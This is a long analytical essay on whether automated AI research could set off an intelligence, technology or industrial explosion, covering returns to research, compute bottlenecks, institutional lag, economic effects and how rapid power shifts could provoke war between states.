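| 1.89 (language models, central estimate) | 37% shorter | 12 months | about 60 times today's |
| 1.39 (average of three subfields) | 24% shorter | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| 1.07 (language models, low end) | 6% shorter | 32 months | 1.8 times today's |
| 0.727 (computer vision, low end) | 44% longer | 22 years | 4% of today's |

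If r is 1.07, progress accelerates, but so slowly that the software would have to double about 37 times before the pace rose tenfold. That would make it roughly a hundred billion times better, and it would probably run into physical limits long before then. An intelligence explosion therefore requires an r comfortably above 1.

The example also assumes an oddly high λ of 1.40, which can't be seen from r alone. At that value, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. In Ord's account of the underlying model, λ can't exceed 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Keeping r at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

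A bigger problem is that the example starts from today's pace of progress, although full automation is supposed to multiply the workforce by a thousand or more. If the model is taken literally, with λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster. That is not credible, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have only checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year. Starting from today's pace avoids this result, but it also leaves out any immediate speed-up that would really occur.

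The historical estimates of r are weak too. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who published in a subfield, so their estimates depend on where they drew its boundaries. Their data also come from years when companies were buying far more chips. Some algorithms help mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind current language models. Part of the apparent improvement in software may therefore have come from more computing power, in which case r would be lower if the chips stayed fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

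### Chips for experiments

An automated workforce could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips for its experiments stayed the same. Aschenbrenner thought this was the most important bottleneck. Whether it would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale. If σ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less and less, and the supply of chips limits what they can achieve, however many there are.

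In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how much computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, that would suggest it is a good substitute for employees. Whitfill and Wu's baseline model puts σ at 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in computing per employee. At that value, an explosion is possible if r is high enough.

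But larger models may need larger experiments to improve them. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, rather than measuring its raw computing power. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as AI improves, in which case human researchers could have set one off without any help from AI.

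The study doesn't settle which of these two answers is right. It has 27 observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change over the decade would distort them, and Whitfill and Wu say that the second estimate in particular could then be badly wrong.

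Ho and Whitfill tried a case in between, with σ equal to 1 and computing power accounting for about two-thirds of research output. With the chips fixed, a given percentage increase in researchers has only a third of the effect it otherwise would. This cut the returns to research effort about threefold, to below 1, so the loop would fade.

Even if the feedback loop fades, progress could be fast for a while. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, uses a standard formula in which computing power is a mild bottleneck, with σ at about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30, well above Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration. This ceiling is very sensitive to σ, however. With equal weights on labour and computing power,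 it falls from 32 at a σ of 0.83 to 2 at a σ of 0.5.

Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms help only while a company has enough computing power to exploit them. If the company stopped adding chips, its systems would eventually stop improving, however good its researchers were. That may be too pessimistic, because companies' chip stocks have grown so fast that they have had little reason to look for algorithms that suit a fixed stock. In practice, the stock also wouldn't stay fixed for long. AI computing capacity worldwide grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the one through software alone, but it could keep AI improving after a purely software-driven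 explosion had stalled.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies now get around the shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. This method suits AI research, where an AI agent can change training code, run it and see whether the result improves, better than it suits biology, where feedback often requires slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate narrowly at first, with AI getting rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work.

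Some parts of AI research may also resist automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to simply counting researchers, because doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

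AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people hold up progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all, so the automated workforce is spread across more work without growing. People always do some of the research in this model, but an explosion is still possible if their share of the work shrinks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues say that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) reached a similar conclusion about automating software and hardware research together.

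To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli used the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of task lengths in METR's collection, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Only 46 per cent of the trend comes from better software, so with the chips fixed a doubling would take about 285 days. Even so, the returns for capability are 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, while those for efficiency are 1.07, barely above it.

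Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

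The finding about capability looks less secure than the simulations suggest. It relies on 96 tasks whose lengths METR could measure by timing people, and real research includes long, vague problems that may not follow the same pattern. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks like those METR tests. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so the 49 per cent does not account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

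Partial automation could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Once that algorithm needs almost no compute, the other uses nearly all of it, and improving the first further makes almost no difference. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

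### How long each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, with every small improvement taking effect immediately. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and the longest training runs take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks, so the software would have to double in quality several times during a single training run. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and better algorithms shorten training, but it is unclear how much either method can help.

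Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*. He illustrates its importance with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on the computers they are working to speed up. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, at which point progress becomes infinite.

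The result depends entirely on the rounds getting shorter without limit. If every round takes at least a week, for example, only a finite number fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so progress can't become infinite however large the gains are, though it can still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks a minimum round length is likely, because the quickest loops, such as rewriting the tools around a model, improve only a small part of what makes AI better, and designing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off.

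Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up in AI progress, the pace Aschenbrenner expected, would bring many of the dangers by itself. For volatility in the 2030s, the size of the speed-up and how long it lasts therefore matter more than whether growth "explodes" towards infinity.

In Ord's analysis, whether progress runs away depends on how it responds to better AI at *every* level of quality, including levels far beyond anything that exists. Returns measured over a finite period can't settle this mathematical question without strong assumptions about the shape of the relationship. An r of 1.4 today could fall below 1 as easy ideas run out, and a low r could rise later. In Chan and colleagues' equation, an accelerating growth rate leads to infinite progress at a definite date. But if AI capabilities grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the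 rate kept rising by ten points a month, that date would never come. Ord still counts high measured returns as limited evidence for an explosion. The measurements are also noisy, and small differences near the threshold change the outcome.

### AI research in 2026

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. AI led about 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development early in 2026, with only high-level human supervision, and 26 per cent in August. To calculate this share, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It hasn't published the categories, so outsiders can't check the result.

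Some evidence also suggests that AI is improving at judgement, which people often expect it to take over last. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic of decisions about how to proceed with AI research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

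None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. A company could automate a quarter of its research tasks and still be limited by the other three-quarters. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must double research productivity, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

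The actual gain looks smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

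This conclusion is less firm than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, about as fast as research inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Putting that number into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already be strong enough. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The pace of efficiency progress also mattered most in Tadepalli's simulations, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

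Experiments may not soon show whether automated AI research would run into diminishing returns. In a model of AI research by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), ideas are like apples on a tree, and AI can pick them only up to a certain height. It picks the low ones quickly and then gets stuck. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post about the model on the forum LessWrong, warns that experiments in the next year or two will probably involve AI that can't yet do the whole job. Such systems would show diminishing returns even if a later system that could reach the top of the tree would not.

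## From faster AI to faster technology, and why institutions would lag

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that faster AI would speed up most research, not only AI research, because every science depends on research labour and AI could supply far more of it than people do. They call the result a *technology explosion*, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress. They think AI would more likely than not produce a century of progress in the ten years after AI systems together begin doing as much research as all human researchers. For comparison, the century that ended in 2025 brought penicillin, the atomic bomb, the structure of DNA, the computer and the internet.

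### How much research a century takes

Their equation has the same form as the one for AI software:

(dA/dt)/A = αS<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology in the whole economy, S is total research effort and α (alpha) is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about 30-fold. They set β at 2.4, far above Ho and Whitfill's average of 1.01 for AI software, because ideas in the wider economy have become much harder to find. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers in the world grew about 20-fold, but the pace of progress stayed roughly constant.

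With these values, λ/β (the r of the software loop) is only about 0.31, so technology in general would not keep accelerating on its own. A technology explosion therefore needs AI to supply more research labour each year.

Research effort normally grows by about 4 per cent a year, which in this model improves technology by 1.25 per cent a year. A century at that rate makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive. Fitting that century into ten years requires progress to be ten times as fast, so research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. Effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, since ideas now get harder to find ten times as fast. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Effort can't jump overnight, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find that with smooth growth it would have to double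 roughly every year, or increase about a thousandfold over the decade.

The human research workforce grows by about half in a decade. By the paper's estimate, AI research effort already grows about 25-fold a year, because companies have 2.5 times as many chips for running AI each year and a given level of ability takes a tenth as much computing to run. The paper's conservative case assumes that a shortage of electric power has stopped training runs from getting bigger and that software has no feedback loop, so the argument would still hold if r were low. Effort in this case still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (The paper's summary gives ten billion, which conflicts with its own table.) In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress.

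The estimate counts cheaper copies as more research, so Tadepalli's objection to simply counting researchers applies here. But the conservative case exceeds the requirement by a factor of ten thousand, so the count could be badly wrong without changing the result. The larger doubts are about things that more thinking can't provide.

### Laboratories and waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse account for laboratories by splitting research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P, so that S becomes C<sup>0.7</sup>P<sup>0.3</sup>. They take the 0.7 from labour's share of research spending. If P doesn't grow, the initial jump in cognitive labour has to be 3.7 times larger, and cognitive labour then has to grow 57 per cent a year instead of 40. Over the decade, that compounds to about 7,400-fold growth, compared with 620-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold growth, which is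 still a thousandth of the growth in their conservative case.

The correction is this mild because the formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu could not establish whether σ is above or below 1 even for AI research, and there is little reason to expect thinking to replace equipment more easily in chemistry or medicine. If σ were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited thinking would speed up progress by a factor of at most about 2.5 until somebody built more laboratories. A tenfold speed-up would require a σ above about 0.7.

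Some research also has to happen in sequence. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however many scientists work on it. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version of the model in which extra researchers take the most easily divided tasks first, until newcomers have almost nothing useful to do. Each tenfold increase in research effort then adds the same amount to the pace of progress. The ten-million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times faster, close enough to the tenfold target that they say the case "no longer seems clear".

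The case is weaker than that because progress reaches 13 times today's pace only at the end of the decade. The average is about seven times, which gives 70 years of progress in ten, and this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The paper's main text still calls a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. Seventy years' worth would still be a lot to cope with, but the paper's stronger claim depends on research being easier to divide than this calculation assumes.

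Trammell (2026), the economist who suggested this correction to them, has since developed it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in the next ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. Better tools would let more engineers work at once. For example, they could test many changes at the same time with an accurate simulator of the production line.

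Trammell argues that these tools have to keep improving as the number of researchers grows. If they improve as fast as research effort grows, a technological explosion happens as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion happens more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, growth may settle at a higher rate without accelerating further. He says researchers have barely studied which case is realistic, but he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

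The best reply to these doubts is that progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology need few slow experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, though it does not explain why they fold as they do. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match what it produced in one year. But a field that advances quickly can also shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did in the United States, where it is now less than 1 per cent of output. Uneven progress is also dangerous. If the design of new organisms advanced by a century while clinical trials advanced by ten years, people would learn to make diseases much faster than they learned to cure them.

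### Factories that build factories

An *industrial explosion* would follow if robots and AI could build more robots, factories and chips with little human help. So far, the supply of workers has limited how fast an economy can accumulate machines, because a company that doubles its factories without finding more workers leaves the new ones idle. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that reinvesting much more becomes worthwhile once factories can make robot workers too.

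The robots would have to mine and refine materials, make parts, assemble other robots, and build power stations and chip factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Binder thinks the robots lack adequate control, since people have used remotely operated machines for decades to perform surgery and build underwater structures. He thinks an AI system that could do every remote job could also operate such machines. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. But the consultancy Deloitte expects the world to have only about 5.5 million industrial robots in 2026, compared with more than three billion human workers.

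Binder estimated the speed of growth using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. He replaced the workers with robots and chips, and used a method of the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In his calculation, physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction times. If people consume half the output, it doubles every 20 months.

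MacAskill and Moorhouse get two and a half years from a cruder calculation, which assumes that automated factories can double in number every two years but devote only three-quarters of their capacity to doing so. They also think doublings within days or weeks are conceivable, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. The comparison is weak evidence about steelworks, because flies grow by eating food that other organisms have already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that flies, unlike steelworks, don't need planning permission.

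All these rates apply to an economy that robots already run. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If AGI arrived in 2030, much of the 2030s would pass before industry reached full speed.

Raw materials probably wouldn't stop the early doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a hundredfold rise in energy use, all from solar power, would require 20 billion tons of copper. That is three times the known reserves, discovered resources and estimated undiscovered deposits combined, so the copper would run out after about five doublings unless miners learned to extract it from poorer rock. *The industrial explosion*, a LessWrong post, argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. A commenter replied that for most of history people lived at the Malthusian limit, where land and food held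 the population down.

### What one missing task can do to growth

Economists' forecasts of growth differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Aschenbrenner's 30 per cent a year with scenarios in which AI adds 0.68 percentage points a year, based on a study by the bank Goldman Sachs, or 0.12, based on one by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Binder objects that the lowest estimate essentially holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level, which is a fair complaint about using it to forecast the 2030s. But some economists who allow for much more capable AI still expect slow growth.

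Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the tasks in an economy are "weak links", so that the scarcest task limits total output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. In one exercise, they suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of American GDP. GDP rises by only about 18 per cent, because the work behind the other two-thirds goes on as before.

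They also projected future automation, including the automation of research. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth reaches 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and comes close to 10 per cent by 2040. The second projection would easily beat the world economy's record growth of 1960–75, while the first would stay well below it for the next fifty years.

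These figures rest on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks each industry had automated, a step they describe as "heroic". They infer from the answers that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Halving ChatGPT's automation rates cuts that minimum to 0.1 points.

Binder responds to the weak-links problem by arguing that workers replaced by robots can do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This argument works for factory tasks that most people could learn, but less well if a remaining task requires a rare skill.

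The two forecasts also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, which includes the cost of teaching children and looking after elderly patients. Binder forecasts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. If an economy doubled its production of steel and drones every year while their prices collapsed, measured GDP could still grow slowly and consist increasingly of human services. Slow GDP growth would therefore be poor evidence that nothing dangerous was happening, because a state's capacity to make weapons depends on physical output.

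### A century of decisions in ten years

To show how rapid progress would affect decision-making, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis, in late 1928, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced on them within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

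This picture is misleading because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, if everything sped up tenfold, including people's thinking, the same events would just happen sooner. The trouble comes from technology speeding up while people don't. Their second thought experiment captures this better. The century still lasts a hundred years and brings the same inventions, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, so people have a tenth of the usual time to understand each new development and decide what to do about it.

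In the second version, governments would face more crises per year, and the crises would overlap. In the compressed century, the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year on average. Kennedy's advisers gave most of their attention to Cuba for thirteen days, and they would have had a harder time if an epidemic and a banking collapse had come in the same two weeks. Unlike Aschenbrenner's argument, this version doesn't need each crisis to run faster, since Soviet ships would still have taken days to cross the Atlantic.

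This kind of argument also has to explain why the fast-growing decades after 1947 were calm. Perhaps change was still slow compared with human lives. At 2.8 per cent a year, output per person doubles in about 25 years, long enough for a generation to grow up with the new machines and for parliaments to pass and amend several rounds of laws. At ten times that rate, it would double in less than three years. If this is right, institutions stop keeping up beyond some speed, but nobody knows what that speed is, and the post-war record shows only that the richest countries stayed below it.

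### Timetables that technology can't shorten

Some delays are written into law. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this rule may help explain why the committee for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine met almost a month after the company announced its trial results. But the rule accounts for only about half of that wait. The agency authorised the vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, which shows that institutions can move quickly when they regard something as an emergency.

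Elections are harder to speed up. An American president serves for four years, so if technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, voters would choose one president for what would now be forty years of progress. A candidate's opinions on AI during the campaign might have little to do with the decisions they faced as president two years later.

Governments could also be slow to notice what was happening. Every five years, the Census Bureau surveys what American industries buy from one another, and compiling the results into tables takes years more. The newest tables Binder could use in August 2026 described the economy of 2017. If physical output doubled every year, industry would grow 32-fold between one survey and the next.

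### Jobs, prices and markets

Economists disagree even about the direction of wages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse during the transition to AGI, depending on the scenario. Unrest could follow even if the economy did well. In Jones and Tonetti's exercise with infinitely productive AI, cognitive tasks cost nothing, so the people who now earn a third of GDP by doing them lose that income. Total output rises by only 18 per cent, but everyone else's income rises by about 77 per cent on average, while cognitive workers have to find another occupation. Their loss is almost twice society's gain. Governments could tax the winners to compensate them, but a tax on that scale would set off one of the largest political fights in any country's history.

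The exercise assumes that everything happens at once. In reality, displaced workers might find manual jobs fairly easily for a while. Binder expects a construction boom at first, in which investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, idle factories reopen, and more people than before may work in them. Prices of physical goods would rise in the short run, so the first complaints about an industrial explosion might be about the price of a house or a car, while office workers were losing their jobs and owners of machinery were getting rich. Later, as robots took over manual work too, most income would go to the owners of capital and land. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that wealth is already distributed much more unequally than income, and that people without wealth would find it increasingly hard to catch up by working.

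Financial markets could be unstable before any of this happened. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, AGI would raise companies' expected profits but also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Investors who agreed that AGI was coming could therefore disagree about whether share prices should rise or fall. If investors paid for robot factories and data centres on the assumption that AGI was close, and it turned out to be ten years away, the boom would end in a crash. If enough people bet on an intelligence explosion at the wrong time, there could be financial upheaval around 2030 even without one.

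Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward its dangers. The economy gets most of the benefits only after AI has taken over nearly every link in the chain, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

### The case for slow diffusion

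Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that institutions are slow but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In slides on the argument, Narayanan separates invention (a new method, such as language models), innovation (a product built on it, such as an AI code editor) and diffusion (people adopting the product and adapting their work to it). Invention can be fast while innovation and diffusion are slow. He stresses the gap between models and products because a model's test scores don't show whether people will find the product useful. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do, because regulators and organisations limit how fast it is adopted.

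On this view, slow institutions slow technology down. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system has ten years to discover its faults. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead see slow institutions as unable to respond in time. Both views can be right about different technologies, depending on whether a technology needs an institution's permission before it can affect people. A medical AI system usually needs permission, but a criminal can use AI to attack a bank without it. An AI company can also adopt its own systems without persuading anyone else, as Anthropic has done with its programming. Slow diffusion could therefore hold back many of the benefits while barely reducing some of the dangers.

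*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual change isn't necessarily normal, since a change can take a long time and still be unlike anything before it. That is true, and it matters for how the world looks in 2060, but it is compatible with most of what the slow-diffusion view claims about the years around 2030.

Binder argues that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which he calls a "rounding error" when AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. He thinks AI workers would spread more like skilled migrants entering an economy than like cars or railways, because an employer could give them tasks without redesigning the business. He also notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. In his view, regulation might hold robots back in one country, but the countries that allowed them would soon be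 much richer, and others would be tempted to follow.

A difference of a few years matters for a claim about the years around 2030. His comparison with skilled migrants also assumes AI that can do whatever a skilled person can, including the parts of a job that nobody has written down. Systems that fall short of that need people to check their work and reorganise tasks around them, so Narayanan's slow stages would apply. Widespread use of a chatbot is weak evidence against Narayanan, because asking it questions requires much less adaptation than letting it run a power station.

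### Could AI speed up institutions?

AI might help governments as well as overwhelm them. A minister with expert AI advisers could get a competent analysis of a new weapon or a draft treaty within minutes instead of months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such advisers might help a great deal, and they want companies to build tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice before an explosion begins. They also propose removing rules that make it needlessly difficult for governments to use advanced AI. Two rival states that didn't trust each other to keep an agreement might even have AI systems monitor and enforce it.

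AI advice may come too late for some decisions. AI could become good enough to speed up weapons research before governments have reason to trust its advice. Some choices, such as an agreement to share power, are also possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect human reading speed and official schedules to limit what AI advisers can achieve. Faster drafting would save little time if a committee still had to wait 15 days to meet.

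Checking may be the hardest part to speed up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats verification as the last weak link, since even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent in which people check the results would hold back everything else. The paper is about economic growth, but the same problem arises in government. A minister who checks every recommendation works at human speed, and could keep up with the technology only by giving up those checks and relying on systems whose mistakes nobody in the ministry would notice.

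## How a fast shift in power could lead to war between states

A technology explosion probably wouldn't reach every country at the same time. If one state's weapons began to improve ten times faster than a rival's, the rival might prefer to fight before it fell too far behind, even if neither government wanted a war for its own sake. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and they developed the theory long before anyone applied it to AI.

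### Why a declining state might attack

War is hard to explain as a rational choice because fighting destroys things that both sides want. If two governments agreed on how a war would probably go, they could divide what is in dispute accordingly and avoid the destruction. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why governments sometimes can't reach such a deal.

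Secrecy is one possible cause of war. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

The other reason applies even when each side knows everything about the other. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no world government exists to enforce that promise. Its rival has to compare fighting today with the deal it will have to accept later.

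Suppose two states dispute a territory that is worth 1 to its holder in each of two periods. If they fight now, the declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning, and the winner keeps the territory for both periods. The declining state would lose 0.1 from the fighting whether or not it won, so war now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to it. In the first period, the rising state can offer at most the whole territory, worth 1. In the second, it will offer only enough to make war not worth fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 0.2 by then, that offer is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is then worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks in the first period. If its chance drops only to 0.7, peace can be worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the declining state has no reason to attack.

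Even in the bad case, both states could do better by bargaining than by fighting. If the declining state kept 80 per cent of the territory in both periods, it would get 1.6 in total and the rising state 0.4. Each would get more than it would from war, assuming that the rising state would also lose 0.1 by fighting. But the rising state could demand nearly everything in the second period, and the declining state knows this in advance.

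Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars where striking first brings an advantage and wars over territory, such as the Golan Heights, that makes its holder stronger. The shift has to be fast as well as large, because a rising state can offset a rival's slow decline with concessions spread over many years. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 a year indefinitely, and their leaders value each year 10 per cent less than the one before. If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.8 to 0.2 over thirty years, the rising state would have to concede 97 per cent of the territory in the first year to keep the peace. If the same fall took ten years, it would have to concede 133 per cent, which is impossible. If a century of technological change happened in a decade, a decline that concessions would otherwise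 have offset could lead to war.

The historical record is mixed. German generals in 1914 expected Russia's army to become too strong for them within a few years, and historians still argue about how much this fear contributed to the war. But the United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own, and didn't attack.

The declining state also has no incentive to attack if its losses from war would be high enough. In the two-period example, where its chance of winning drops to 0.2, it no longer gains by attacking once those losses exceed 0.6. Losses from a nuclear war would be far above that level for almost any prize. Whether the theory applies to AI therefore depends on how large a military lead AI could produce and whether nuclear deterrence would survive it.

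### What a decisive lead would consist of

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority in everything short of nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which a rival's nuclear weapons no longer protect it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

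A later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), mentions missile defences, new kinds of drones and highly destructive cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence would benefit less from any particular weapon than from inventing and fielding the next one before its rivals could. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, put more emphasis on surprise, telling a Senate committee that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

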